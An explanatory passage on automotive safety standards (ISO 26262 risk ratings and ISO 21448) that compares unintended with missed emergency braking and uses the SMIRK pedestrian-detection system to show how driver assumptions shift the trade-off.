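The two errors differ in exposure. Unintended braking is dangerous whenever another vehicle is following closely, which happens on most drives, while missing braking is dangerous only in the rare emergency that the driver has failed to handle. For example, if engineers rate both errors S3 for severity and C2 for controllability, unintended braking with the highest exposure, E4, reaches level C, the second strictest. Missing braking with the lowest relevant exposure, E1, then needs only ordinary quality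 management.

The standard therefore tends to treat unintended braking as the worse error, whereas the track tests treat missed braking as worse. The standard's approach makes sense for electronic faults, because a car whose emergency braking system fails is no more dangerous than a car without one, while random braking adds a new danger. The reasoning is weaker for a doubtful detection, because an obstacle may already be in front of the car. The general rarity of emergencies is then of little use in judging whether this one is real.

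ISO 21448 calls for engineers to find the conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, such as a low sun or a metal sign on a crest, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It covers both unnecessary braking and failure to brake but sets no universal limit for either. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its own target and calculate how much testing that target requires, for example with the 3/r formula. The balance between the two errors depends on the hazard analysis. SMIRK's developers followed this standard and accepted more missed pedestrians because they counted on an attentive driver. Another team that assumed a distracted driver could reach the opposite conclusion under the same standard.
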